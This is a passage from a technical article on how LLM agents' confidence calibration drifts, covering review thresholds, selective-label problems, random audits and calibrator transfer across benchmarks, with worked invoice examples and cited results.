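Multiplying the agent's own stated confidences adds another error, because those may be wrong at each step. Lin and colleagues separated the effects of overconfidence and correlation by having Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. The model was right on 73% to 79% of the questions but stated confidences of 0.90 to 0.98. Errors were measurably correlated in only one condition, where the model answered maths problems in a shared context. There, the stated confidences multiplied to 0.84 on average, while the product of the actual success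 rates was 0.37 and 42% of the chains succeeded. Almost all of the error came from overconfidence at individual steps. Correlation had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, raising the success rate about 5 points above the product of the actual rates. A simple regression on summaries of the step confidences removed much of the error without modelling correlation.

Because the questions were unrelated, an error on one was unlikely to cause an error on another. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent gets a response to each action, Lin and colleagues found stronger dependence between steps under their stricter definitions of a correct step. Under their most lenient definition, multiplying the Qwen3.5-9B model's success rates for the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete those steps without an error, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the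 actual figure was 27%.

### Late overconfidence in agent runs

An operator can avoid multiplying per-step probabilities by asking the agent, at every step, for the probability that the whole run will succeed. These forecasts should be calibrated separately at each step. For example, among runs that reach step 4 with a forecast of 0.80, 80% should succeed.

Lin and colleagues propose a metric for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the run's final outcome and computes ECE over all the pairs. It needs outcome labels only for finished runs, not for individual steps. But because it pools all checkpoints, errors at early ones can cancel errors at late ones, as with the typed and handwritten invoices.

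That happened in their first test. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several articles, with at most six steps for each question. The TC-ECE was 0.125. Broken down by step, the forecasts were:

| Step | Runs reaching it | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap after pooled recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
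| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and badly overconfident by the end. Most runs finished in three steps, and the ones still going were mostly failing. The agent lowered its forecast after step 3, but not nearly enough.

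The last column is the most worrying for anyone who recalibrates on pooled data. Fitting one increasing curve to all the forecasts lowered TC-ECE to an apparently excellent 0.028 but made the gaps at steps 5 and 6 slightly worse.

The pattern is visible only if the gap keeps its sign. Lin and colleagues also computed ECE separately by step, and the worst step had 2.3 times the pooled value. This ratio is weak evidence because ECE is biased upwards in small groups. When they simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, the median ratio was 2.2. Their minimum of 30 cases per step also excluded steps 5 and 6, which had the largest gaps. A mean gap needs fewer cases than a binned ECE, so it is worth reporting for small groups, along with the number of cases.

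They repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions and with two smaller models on ALFWorld's household tasks, where runs could last up to 50 steps. For the questions, early means steps 1 and 2, and late means step 4 onwards. For the household tasks, early means the first ten steps, and late means the last ten.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
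| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.66 | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 0.72 | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.51 | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.32 | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were more overconfident late than early, although only two began underconfident. The evidence is strongest for the household tasks, with 512 runs for Qwen and 416 for Llama. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints. Gemini succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but was worse calibrated. The runs of up to 50 steps all come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and from one simulated benchmark.

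*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) provides related evidence from a model reasoning without tools. On 300 school maths problems, the calibration error of the model's token probabilities, measured against the final answer, grew with each reasoning step.

Checking individual steps would not have revealed the late overconfidence in ALFWorld. Both models were underconfident about their individual actions throughout, but were most overconfident about the run near its end. For Qwen, the late gap was −0.31 for actions and +0.42 for the run. A confidence threshold on each action would probably also have missed many first errors, because both models' average stated confidence in the action was about 0.85 at the step where a run first went wrong. This error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. In roughly six out of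 ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but no more than about one in ten succeeded.

In the same runs, a regression that used only the step number predicted success better than the agent's own forecasts. Its AUROC was 0.76 with Qwen and 0.77 with Llama, against 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. Llama's forecasts usually ranked successes below failures. For Gemini on the short questions, the step number did not help predict success. The regression might also stop working after the environment changes. It works because long runs usually fail, but if a new tool needed an extra call for every task, successful runs would get longer too.

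None of these tests changed the environment partway through, so they show the masking but not the drift. But the masking would also affect a drift monitor. If an update made late forecasts worse and early ones better, a pooled score could stay the same.

### Would a good judge be enough?

Many operators already use a language model to judge another model's output. If such a judge could recognise every error as it happened, most of this difficulty would go away. Every invoice would get an outcome label, so at 300 invoices a day the operator would have the 820 labels in under three days. The operator would still have to count the errors to see that the error rate had changed, but could also correct each one immediately.

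A real judge makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these distort the measured success rate:

share passed = success rate × sensitivity + error rate × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge passes 97% of correct bookings and rejects 70% of wrong ones. At a true success rate of 95%, it passes 93.65% of all bookings. If the success rate falls to 80% and the judge is as good as before, it passes 83.6%. The operator can solve the equation for the true rate:

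success rate = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.836 − 0.30) / 0.67 = 0.80, the right answer. Lee and colleagues prove that this correction remains valid when the mix of correct and wrong outputs changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not.

A change in the environment can easily violate that condition. Suppose the drop to 80% comes from the renumbered catalogue, and the judge consults the same catalogue as the agent. The new errors look correct to it, so it passes 97% of them. The share passed is then

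0.80 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.97 = 0.9365

exactly as before the change. The corrected success rate comes out at 95%, 15 points too high. More verdicts from the same judge would only make the operator more certain of the wrong number.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how a judge's quality varies, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.40 in maths and 0.09 in biology, where the uncertainty range included zero. On biology answers by another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 0.38. Because the correction divides by this quantity, a weak judge magnifies any error in its assumed sensitivity and specificity. Reusing one model's rates for the other could reverse the conclusion about which was more accurate.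 These were exam answers and nothing drifted over time, but an agent's judge might also face a new subject or a new model.

The operator can remeasure the judge's error rates after a change, but people must label the outcomes, and wrong bookings are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one moves the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. At the invoice agent's 5% error rate, collecting 40 wrong bookings takes about 800 random audits, nearly as many as it takes to distinguish a 7% error rate from 5% without a judge. Planting known errors takes less work, but it only tests the judge on kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

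A judge can still save work, because under conditions that Lee and colleagues identify, combining its verdicts with human labels gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. The labels must be collected after the change, however, because using the old error rates is what turned 80% into 95% in the catalogue example.

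## How a fixed review threshold fails when calibration drifts

An operator can calculate the best review threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, but only if the agent's confidence equals its probability of success. After calibration drifts, a fixed threshold can skip cases that should be reviewed or send cases to review unnecessarily, and the operator may not have the outcome labels needed to detect these mistakes.

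### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs c_l and always fixes an error, while an error that nobody reviews costs c_w. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Review is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which means p < 1 − c_l/c_w

so the agent should act alone only when p is above 1 − c_l/c_w. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the threshold is 0.90. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

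The rule is a version of one C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form in which the cost of declining can vary from case to case. For an invoice agent, the cost of an error probably varies more than the cost of a review. If a wrong booking on a very large invoice costs as much as 100 reviews, the threshold for that invoice is 0.99.

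*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies, so the agent doesn't need an exact estimate of p. An invoice with a 97% chance of success gets the right treatment whether the agent's confidence is 0.92 or 0.99. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision only when it moves a case across the threshold.

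Suppose the agent's confidence is always too high by a constant μ. If the review threshold is set at 0.90, the effective threshold is a true probability of 0.90 − μ. With μ = 0.05, the agent acts alone on cases with true probabilities between 0.85 and 0.90, which a person should have reviewed. If μ is negative, the effective threshold is too high, and people review cases that the agent should have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

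Slight overconfidence adds little cost, because a case just below the threshold costs almost the same whether or not someone reviews it. Suppose there are 10 cases at each percentage point of true probability. An overconfidence of 5 points puts 50 cases on the wrong side of the threshold at an average extra cost of 0.25, or 12.5 in total. An overconfidence of 10 points puts 100 cases on the wrong side at an average of 0.50, or 50 in total, so doubling the overconfidence quadruples the extra cost.

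An agent's cases are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because stated confidence often takes only a few values. If 700 calibrated cases all have confidence 0.95, lowering their confidence by 4 points sends none of them to review, but lowering it by 6 points sends all 700.

Drift also rarely biases every confidence level by the same amount. In the earlier label-shift example, a stated confidence of 0.90 became 13 points too high, but 0.99 became only 2 points too high. By the same odds formula, a stated confidence of 0.96 now corresponds to a 90% chance of success, so the operator should raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.96.

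A single new threshold may not be enough if the drift affects some groups more than others. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An invoice agent could have one for each supplier, but setting them would require outcome labels from every supplier.

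### A thousand invoices a day

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a day with a review threshold of 0.90, and reviewers catch every error they see. The agent assigns 700 invoices a confidence of 0.95 and books them without review, and 95% of them are correct. It assigns the other 300 a confidence of 0.70 and sends them to reviewers. If each unreviewed error costs 10 and each review costs 1, the 35 unreviewed errors cost 350 and the 300 reviews cost 300, for a total of 650 a day. Reviewing every invoice would cost 1,000, so letting the agent book the 700 without review saves 350 a day.

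Then the environment changes, and the agent is right on only 80% of the 700 invoices it still marks 0.95. Now 140 errors pass, and the daily cost rises to 1,700, with 1,400 for the errors and 300 for reviewing the other invoices. Reviewing everything would still cost 1,000, so the threshold that used to save 350 a day now loses twice as much, 700 a day.

The agent's confidence may rise at the same time, for example because a new tool returns cleaner-looking data. Suppose 100 of the invoices that used to go to clerks now score above 0.90, and 64% of them are correct. The agent now books 800 invoices without review. It gets 560 of the other 700 right, for a total of 560 + 64 = 624, or 78%. The remaining 176 are errors, and the daily cost is 1,760 + 200 = 1,960.

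| | Booked without review | Errors that pass | Selective risk | Escalation rate | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 700 | 35 | 5% | 30% | 650 |
| Success rate falls | 700 | 140 | 20% | 30% | 1,700 |
| Success rate falls, confidence rises | 800 | 176 | 22% | 20% | 1,960 |
| Clerks review everything | 0 | 0 | none | 100% | 1,000 |

The fixed threshold causes only part of the added cost. If the success rate on the 700 had fallen only to 91%, the daily cost would have risen to 930, and no threshold could have avoided that increase, because acting alone would still have cost less than review. Below 90%, review costs less, so acting alone is the wrong decision.

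Reviewing everything is the cheapest response only if the operator can't tell which of the 700 invoices the change affected. Suppose 300 of them come from the supplier that renumbered its catalogue and succeed 60% of the time, while the other 400 still succeed 95% of the time. The average success rate is again 80%. If clerks added only that supplier's invoices to the 300 they already review, reviews would cost 600 and errors 200, for a total of 800.

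### A misleading escalation rate

The escalation rate depends only on the confidence scores and the threshold. If the agent gives the same scores while its success rate falls, the escalation rate stays at 30%, and an alarm on that rate never goes off. If confidence rises, the escalation rate falls to 20%, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. Clerks do 100 fewer reviews a day, which saves 100, but the additional errors cost 1,410.

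The clerks' correction rate can also fall, which, like the drop in escalations, wrongly suggests that the agent has improved. Before the change, the clerks corrected 30% of the 300 invoices they saw. Suppose the agent's accuracy on those invoices as a group stays at 70%, so 210 are correct. If 100 of the 300 move above the threshold and 64 of those 100 are correct, the clerks see the other 200, of which 146 are correct. They now correct 27%.

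A review rule can escalate only cases the agent got wrong and still miss most of its errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a language-model agent investigated 60 possible fraud cases. The researchers' rule sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a separate classifier whose score was far from the middle, or if the agent itself asked for review. The rule escalated two cases (3.3%), and the agent was wrong on both. The agent was also wrong on 19 of the other 58, which passed without review. At the costs used here, the total is 192, compared with 60 for reviewing every case. The sample was small, the researchers devised the rule after seeing how the agent failed, and nothing drifted during the test.

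### The missing-label trap

With a fixed threshold, the operator learns the outcomes only of the cases that are reviewed. In the example, clerks check 300 invoices, and the agent books the other 700 without anyone checking them. The drift affects only those 700. On the reviewed invoices, mean confidence is 0.70 and the success rate is 70% both before and after the change, so a calibration report based on the clerks' work shows no gap.

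This is a case of the selective labels problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges tend to detain the defendants they consider risky, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, and the riskiest cases have no outcomes. With a review threshold, the cases that look safest are the ones without outcomes.

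If people evaluate only the cases an agent escalates, their labels cannot reveal drift above the review threshold. The same problem arises widely where earlier decisions screen people in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It could be common among agents too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

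More labels of the same kind don't help, and neither does reweighting them. Reweighting requires every case to have some chance of getting a label, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. With a fixed threshold of 0.90, a case scored 0.95 has no chance of getting one. If an operator fits a new calibration curve to the clerks' labels, the curve is an extrapolation for every score above 0.90.

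Existing remedies for selective labels transfer poorly to this setting. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, which reveals those defendants' outcomes. A single threshold applied to every invoice provides no such variation. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept the experts' judgment as the label wherever experts almost always make the same choice. Here, that would mean counting every high-confidence booking as correct, an assumption that fails when calibration drifts.

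De-Arteaga and colleagues also show that evaluating a model only on the available labels can hide the damage. They used records from a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome exists only if a call worker decides to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated calls did poorly on calls that workers would confidently have screened out, but this showed up only when the test data included those calls. The researchers set the outcomes of the screened-out calls themselves, so the test shows how the failure can arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

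### How random audits repair the estimate

The remedy is to give every case a known chance of being checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) bases its point estimates on two conditions. Among cases that look alike in the records, whether a case is labelled must not depend on its outcome, and every kind of case must have a chance of being labelled. Checking only invoices that draw complaints violates the first condition, and a fixed threshold violates the second. A random audit sample meets both by design.

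Suppose the operator audits each of the 700 unreviewed invoices with a probability of 5%, or about 35 a day. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each error that a check finds as 1/π errors, where π is the probability that the case would get a check:

estimated errors = sum of 1/π over all errors found

An error in the audit sample counts as 1/0.05 = 20, and an error in the clerks' queue counts as 1. The estimate is right on average because each error has probability π of contributing 1/π, so its average contribution is 1.

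After the change, the audits find about 7 errors a day, which stand for 140. The clerks find 90. The estimated total is 230 errors in 1,000 invoices, the true figure. Simply pooling the reviewed and audited invoices would almost completely hide the change:

| Estimated error rate of the agent | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' reviews only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Reviews and audits, unweighted | 27.4% | 29.0% |
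| Reviews and audits, weighted | 12.5% | 23.0% |

These are averages over many days. A single day's estimate of 140 unreviewed errors has a standard error of about 52, and averaging over a week reduces it to about 20. Auditing 1% of the invoices instead of 5% would raise the one-day standard error to about 118, because each error found would count as 100. The sample sizes given in the earlier discussion of audits for detecting changes of different sizes also apply here.

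The audits cost little compared with the loss they can prevent. Before the change, 35 audits a day cost 35 and catch 1.75 errors, which saves 17.5, so the net cost is 17.5 a day. One day of undetected drift wastes 700, equal to the net cost of 40 days of these audits. After the change, each audit saves twice what it costs.

The operator can audit groups at different rates if it weights each error found by the inverse of its group's audit rate. For example, if it audits 20% of new suppliers' invoices and 2% of the rest, each error counts as 5 for new suppliers and 50 for the others. Jarmak makes the same point about a sample with equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, which must be reweighted before it can represent ordinary traffic.

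Checking only low-confidence cases can also mislead reviewers about which kind of mistake is common. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people checked labels that an agent had assigned to records. In a random sample of 293 records, they added 136 missing labels and removed 30 wrong ones. In 25 further records that the agent had flagged as low-confidence, they added 2 labels and removed 25. Someone who saw only the flagged records would have concluded that the agent assigned too many labels, when its usual mistake was to leave labels out. The researchers excluded the flagged records from their reliability estimate because they had oversampled them.

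Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to move the threshold automatically. People review every case below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Each time they find an error, the threshold changes by

η(1 − π − α)/π

where η is a step size and α is the share of errors that the operator is willing to let through unreviewed. In the invoice example, about 27% of errors get through before the change. With α = 0.27, 5% audits and η = 0.001, each error that the clerks find lowers the threshold by 0.00027, and each error that an audit finds raises it by 0.0136. Before the change, the daily movements nearly cancel. Afterwards, the seven audit errors raise the threshold by about 0.095 a day while the clerks' errors lower it by 0.024. It passes 0.95 within about a day, and all 700 invoices go to the clerks.

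Gibbs and colleagues prove that the long-run share of errors that get through approaches α, however badly calibrated the confidence is, as long as errors keep occurring at a steady enough rate. But the number that get through still grows with the total. With 230 errors a day instead of 125, the method lets through about 62 instead of 34. The threshold would fall back as the clerks found more errors, even though reviewing everything would be cheaper. A variant caps unreviewed errors as a share of all cases, a limit that doesn't loosen when the agent gets worse.

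Operators have a more direct safeguard against changes they know about. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the agent, tools and kinds of task it was tested on. After a material change to any of these, the operator runs the agent again, chooses a threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. The operator would still need routine audits to catch unannounced changes, such as a supplier renumbering its catalogue.

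### Underconfidence and overloaded reviewers

An underconfident agent sends too many correct invoices to review. Suppose a repaired tool leaves the scores too low, as in the earlier price-feed example. Of the 700 invoices that used to be marked 0.95, 500 are now marked 0.85, although 95% of them are correct. Clerks review 800 invoices a day instead of 300. Only 10 errors pass unreviewed, but the daily cost rises from 650 to 900.

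Unnecessary review is easier to detect than missed review because the clerks' checks show whether each invoice was correct. They find that 95% of the invoices marked 0.85 are correct, and with 500 of them a day, chance can't plausibly explain the 10-point gap. An unnecessary review also wastes less, at most 1, compared with up to 9 when the agent acts alone on an invoice that needed review.

A high confirmation rate doesn't prove underconfidence. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 items in which a language model had the least confidence. Reviewing those items was still justified at the costs used here, because with an error rate of 12.5%, leaving an item unreviewed would cost 1.25 on average, slightly more than a review. Reviewers also confirmed all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. That result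 is encouraging but weak, because a sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time even if the true error rate were 10%.

For the loss from underconfidence to stay limited, reviewers must also keep up with their workload. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), congestion makes a reviewer's time scarcer, so the reviewer passes more drafts of intermediate risk without checking them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people whose performance improves during a warm-up period and then declines as their workload accumulates. Both build on research about human attention, but these results come from models, not measurements of people reviewing agents.

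If reviewers do tire this way, an underconfident score can let more errors through than a calibrated one would. Suppose the clerks catch 95% of errors when they review 300 invoices a day but only 60% when they review 800. Before the agent became underconfident, 35 errors a day passed without review and the clerks missed about 5 more. Afterwards, the clerks miss 46 of the 115 errors in their queue, and another 10 pass without review. The daily total rises from about 40 to 56, even though the agent is as accurate as before. The extra reviews reduce the number of errors that get through only if the clerks still catch more than about 74% of those in their queue.

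### When reviewers make mistakes too

Imperfect reviewers change the cost rule even when they aren't overloaded. Suppose a reviewed case ends up correct with probability a. Review then costs c_l + (1 − a)c_w on average, and the threshold becomes a − c_l/c_w. If a = 0.90 and the costs are the same as before, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. For the 700 invoices that now succeed 80% of the time, acting alone and review both cost 2 per invoice, so sending them all to clerks would save nothing.

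Chatrath and colleagues express the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together as

reliability = share handled alone × success rate there + share reviewed × a

In the invoice example, reliability before the change is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935, and reviewing everything would lower it to 0.90. After the change, reliability is 0.83, and reviewing everything would raise it to 0.90. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a = 0.90 in their case study of clinical audits. The agents' unreviewed work never reached that success rate, so no threshold could achieve a reliability above 90%. They recommend reporting the lowest value of a at which a threshold still meets its target, so that the operator knows how good the reviewers have to be.

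Treating a as constant is reasonable if reviewers redo the work independently. But clerks who use the renumbered catalogue will miss the errors it causes, as the language-model judge did in the earlier example. If the renumbering causes the whole drop to 80%, the clerks still catch the old kinds of error but none of the 105 new errors. Reviewing everything then costs 2,050 a day (1,000 for reviews and 1,050 for missed errors), compared with 1,700 for leaving the threshold unchanged.

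Random audits by the same clerks would also fail, because they would find errors in 5% of the invoices marked 0.95, just as before the change. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right and list noisy auditors as an open problem. In the catalogue case, the auditors would need the supplier's new code list or its confirmation of what each invoice was for.

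## Experiments that move agents to new tasks, tools and models

Three studies of language-model agents measure how far calibration moves when an agent's environment changes. Zhang and colleagues fitted a confidence score on one kind of task and applied it to others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compares agents with and without tools, and moves search agents from an old copy of Wikipedia to live web search. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applied a success predictor to coding agents that were not in its training data.

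All three experiments replace one benchmark, tool or model with another, and none follows a deployed agent over time. The change affects every case at once, which is rare in a working system. The experiments can therefore show how much damage a particular change does, but not how often or how gradually such changes happen.

### A calibrator built from the whole run

Zhang and colleagues call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The 48 features that it computes from a run's token probabilities fall into four groups:

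| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | average change in confidence between steps, largest single drop |
| Position | 14 | confidence in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | how much confidence varies between the tokens of one step |
| Structure | 5 | number of steps, average tokens per step |

The logistic regression combines them into a confidence:

confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

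Each weight w shows how strongly a feature counts for or against success. The constant b raises or lowers every score, so it partly reflects how often the agent succeeded on the tasks used for fitting. A "full" version keeps all 48 features, while a "reduced" version penalizes the size of the weights so that many become exactly zero. The reduced version kept 5 to 15 features on most benchmarks.

The main transfer tests ran GPT-4.1 in a simple agent framework where it acts by writing Python code, including calls to web search. They used eight benchmarks, with 500 tasks from most of them, 448 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 165 from GAIA (multi-step assistant tasks that need several tools). Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each run succeeded by comparing the final answer with the reference answer. It agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a checked subset, so small differences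 in ECE deserve little weight.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. For comparison, they also fitted one on the target benchmark itself and tested it on runs held out from the fitting. These are the results for the reduced version:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE, fitted on target | ECE after the move | AUROC, fitted on target | AUROC after the move |
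|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA are mostly short factual questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MATH500 consists of competition problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of questions meant to be hard even for experts.

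In the last row, the calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on that exam, but its confidence was off by 50 percentage points on average. With GPT-4o as the agent, the same transfer gave an ECE of 0.457.

### Most of the error can come from a change in difficulty

The Brier scores help explain the 50-point error. If confidence is too high by about the same amount everywhere and separates successes from failures only weakly, the Brier score is roughly r(1 − r) plus the square of the gap, where r is the success rate. After the move to Humanity's Last Exam the Brier score was 0.349, so

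r(1 − r) ≈ 0.349 − 0.504² ≈ 0.095

which gives a success rate of about 11%. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro, using a calibrator that had moved in the opposite direction, gives about 85%. Mean confidence therefore fell from around 0.85 on MMLU-Pro to around 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, while the success rate fell by about 74 points. The calibrator's features did reflect the harder tasks, but they accounted for only about a third of the drop.

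These are estimates, but they fit the paper's other numbers. Subtracting 0.504 from every score would reduce the Brier score from 0.349 to about 0.095, close to the 0.090 of the calibrator fitted on the target. Lowering b by about 2.5 would have a similar effect and keep every score between 0 and 1. It would turn a confidence of 0.61 into 0.11 without changing the order of the runs. To choose the size of the reduction, an operator needs the new success rate. A sample of 50 randomly chosen runs with verified outcomes would estimate a rate of 11% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

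Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a change in reasoning patterns, because MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice and Humanity's Last Exam needs more complex, open-ended work. They explain the successful move to StrategyQA by its similarly short answers. Answer format may well matter, but the calibrator from MMLU-Pro had an ECE of only 0.081 on MATH500, which also needs open-ended answers. The estimated success rates fit all three results better: about 90% on MATH500 and 84% on StrategyQA, both close to the 85% on MMLU-Pro. An experiment that varied difficulty and answer format separately could settle the question.

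The move from SimpleQA to GPQA differed in that it lowered AUROC, from 0.706 to 0.629, as well as tripling the ECE. Subtracting the gap would leave a Brier score of about 0.238, compared with 0.213 for a calibrator fitted on GPQA. One reason may be that different signals predict success on the two benchmarks. On SimpleQA the useful features were spread across several groups, while on GPQA they were concentrated in the first and last steps. Changing b does not correct weights that were fitted to SimpleQA.

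The full calibrator failed in the opposite way when it was fitted on SimpleQA and applied to MATH500. Its scores stayed at about the right level, because the agent succeeds on most tasks in both benchmarks, but they no longer ranked the runs. Its ECE was 0.093, not much worse than the 0.060 of a calibrator fitted on MATH500, but its AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than chance, compared with the other's 0.788.

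The full results include 56 moves between pairs of benchmarks. With GPT-4.1, the reduced calibrator's ECE was more than twice that of a calibrator fitted on the target in 33 moves and lower in five. AUROC held up better, improving or falling by less than 0.05 in 30 moves, but in 14 of those 30, ECE was still more than twice that of the target-fitted calibrator. So the ranking often survived when the calibration didn't, as the theory of label shift suggests, but nearly half the moves noticeably worsened the ranking too.

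The change from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam might be hard to detect from the runs themselves. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the 48 features in two dimensions, runs from the two benchmarks lay close together. Such plots distort distances, so this is only weak evidence that a new batch of runs can resemble the old one in these features and still have a very different success rate.

### Does a more varied training set help?

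An operator who expects the tasks to change could fit the calibrator on many kinds of task in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried this by pooling 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and testing the result on GAIA, which they had held out:

| Calibrator on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Pooled, full | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| Fitted on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
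| Fitted on GAIA, full | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |

The paper emphasizes that the pooled calibrator had the lowest ECE, but the reduced calibrator fitted on GAIA did better on both other measures, despite having fewer than 165 runs to learn from. The pooled calibrator was barely more informative than assigning every run a confidence of 0.5, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

The low ECE isn't strong evidence that the pooled calibrator learned general signs of success, either. A calibrator fitted only on GPQA reached an ECE of 0.134 on GAIA, also better than the calibrator fitted on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was just 0.537, so it could hardly tell successes from failures. GPQA and GAIA are both hard for this agent, so a calibrator fitted on one may give scores at about the right level for the other.

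Pooling may still help with changes in difficulty. On the seven pooled benchmarks, the calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any benchmark alone. The five structure features, which describe only the length of the run and its steps, reached 0.783 by themselves, probably because they help separate hard benchmarks from easy ones. That could be useful to an operator whose tasks vary in difficulty, but it doesn't identify the failures among equally hard tasks.

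Refitting the calibrator after a change takes less than a second, but finding out whether each run succeeded, so that it can be used for refitting, takes more work. On SimpleQA, Zhang and colleagues found that the logistic regression was more accurate and much more stable than neural networks when they had only 100 to 400 labelled runs.

### Adding a search engine or a code interpreter

*The Confidence Dichotomy* examines how tools affect the confidence that an agent states in its answers. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three set-ups. It answered from memory in the first, could call a tool but kept the same weights in the second, and had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the third. They compared mean confidence only on questions that all three set-ups got wrong, so that differences in confidence couldn't come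 from each set-up getting different questions wrong.

| Tool and questions | Measure | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| | confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| | confidence when wrong | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
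| | confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
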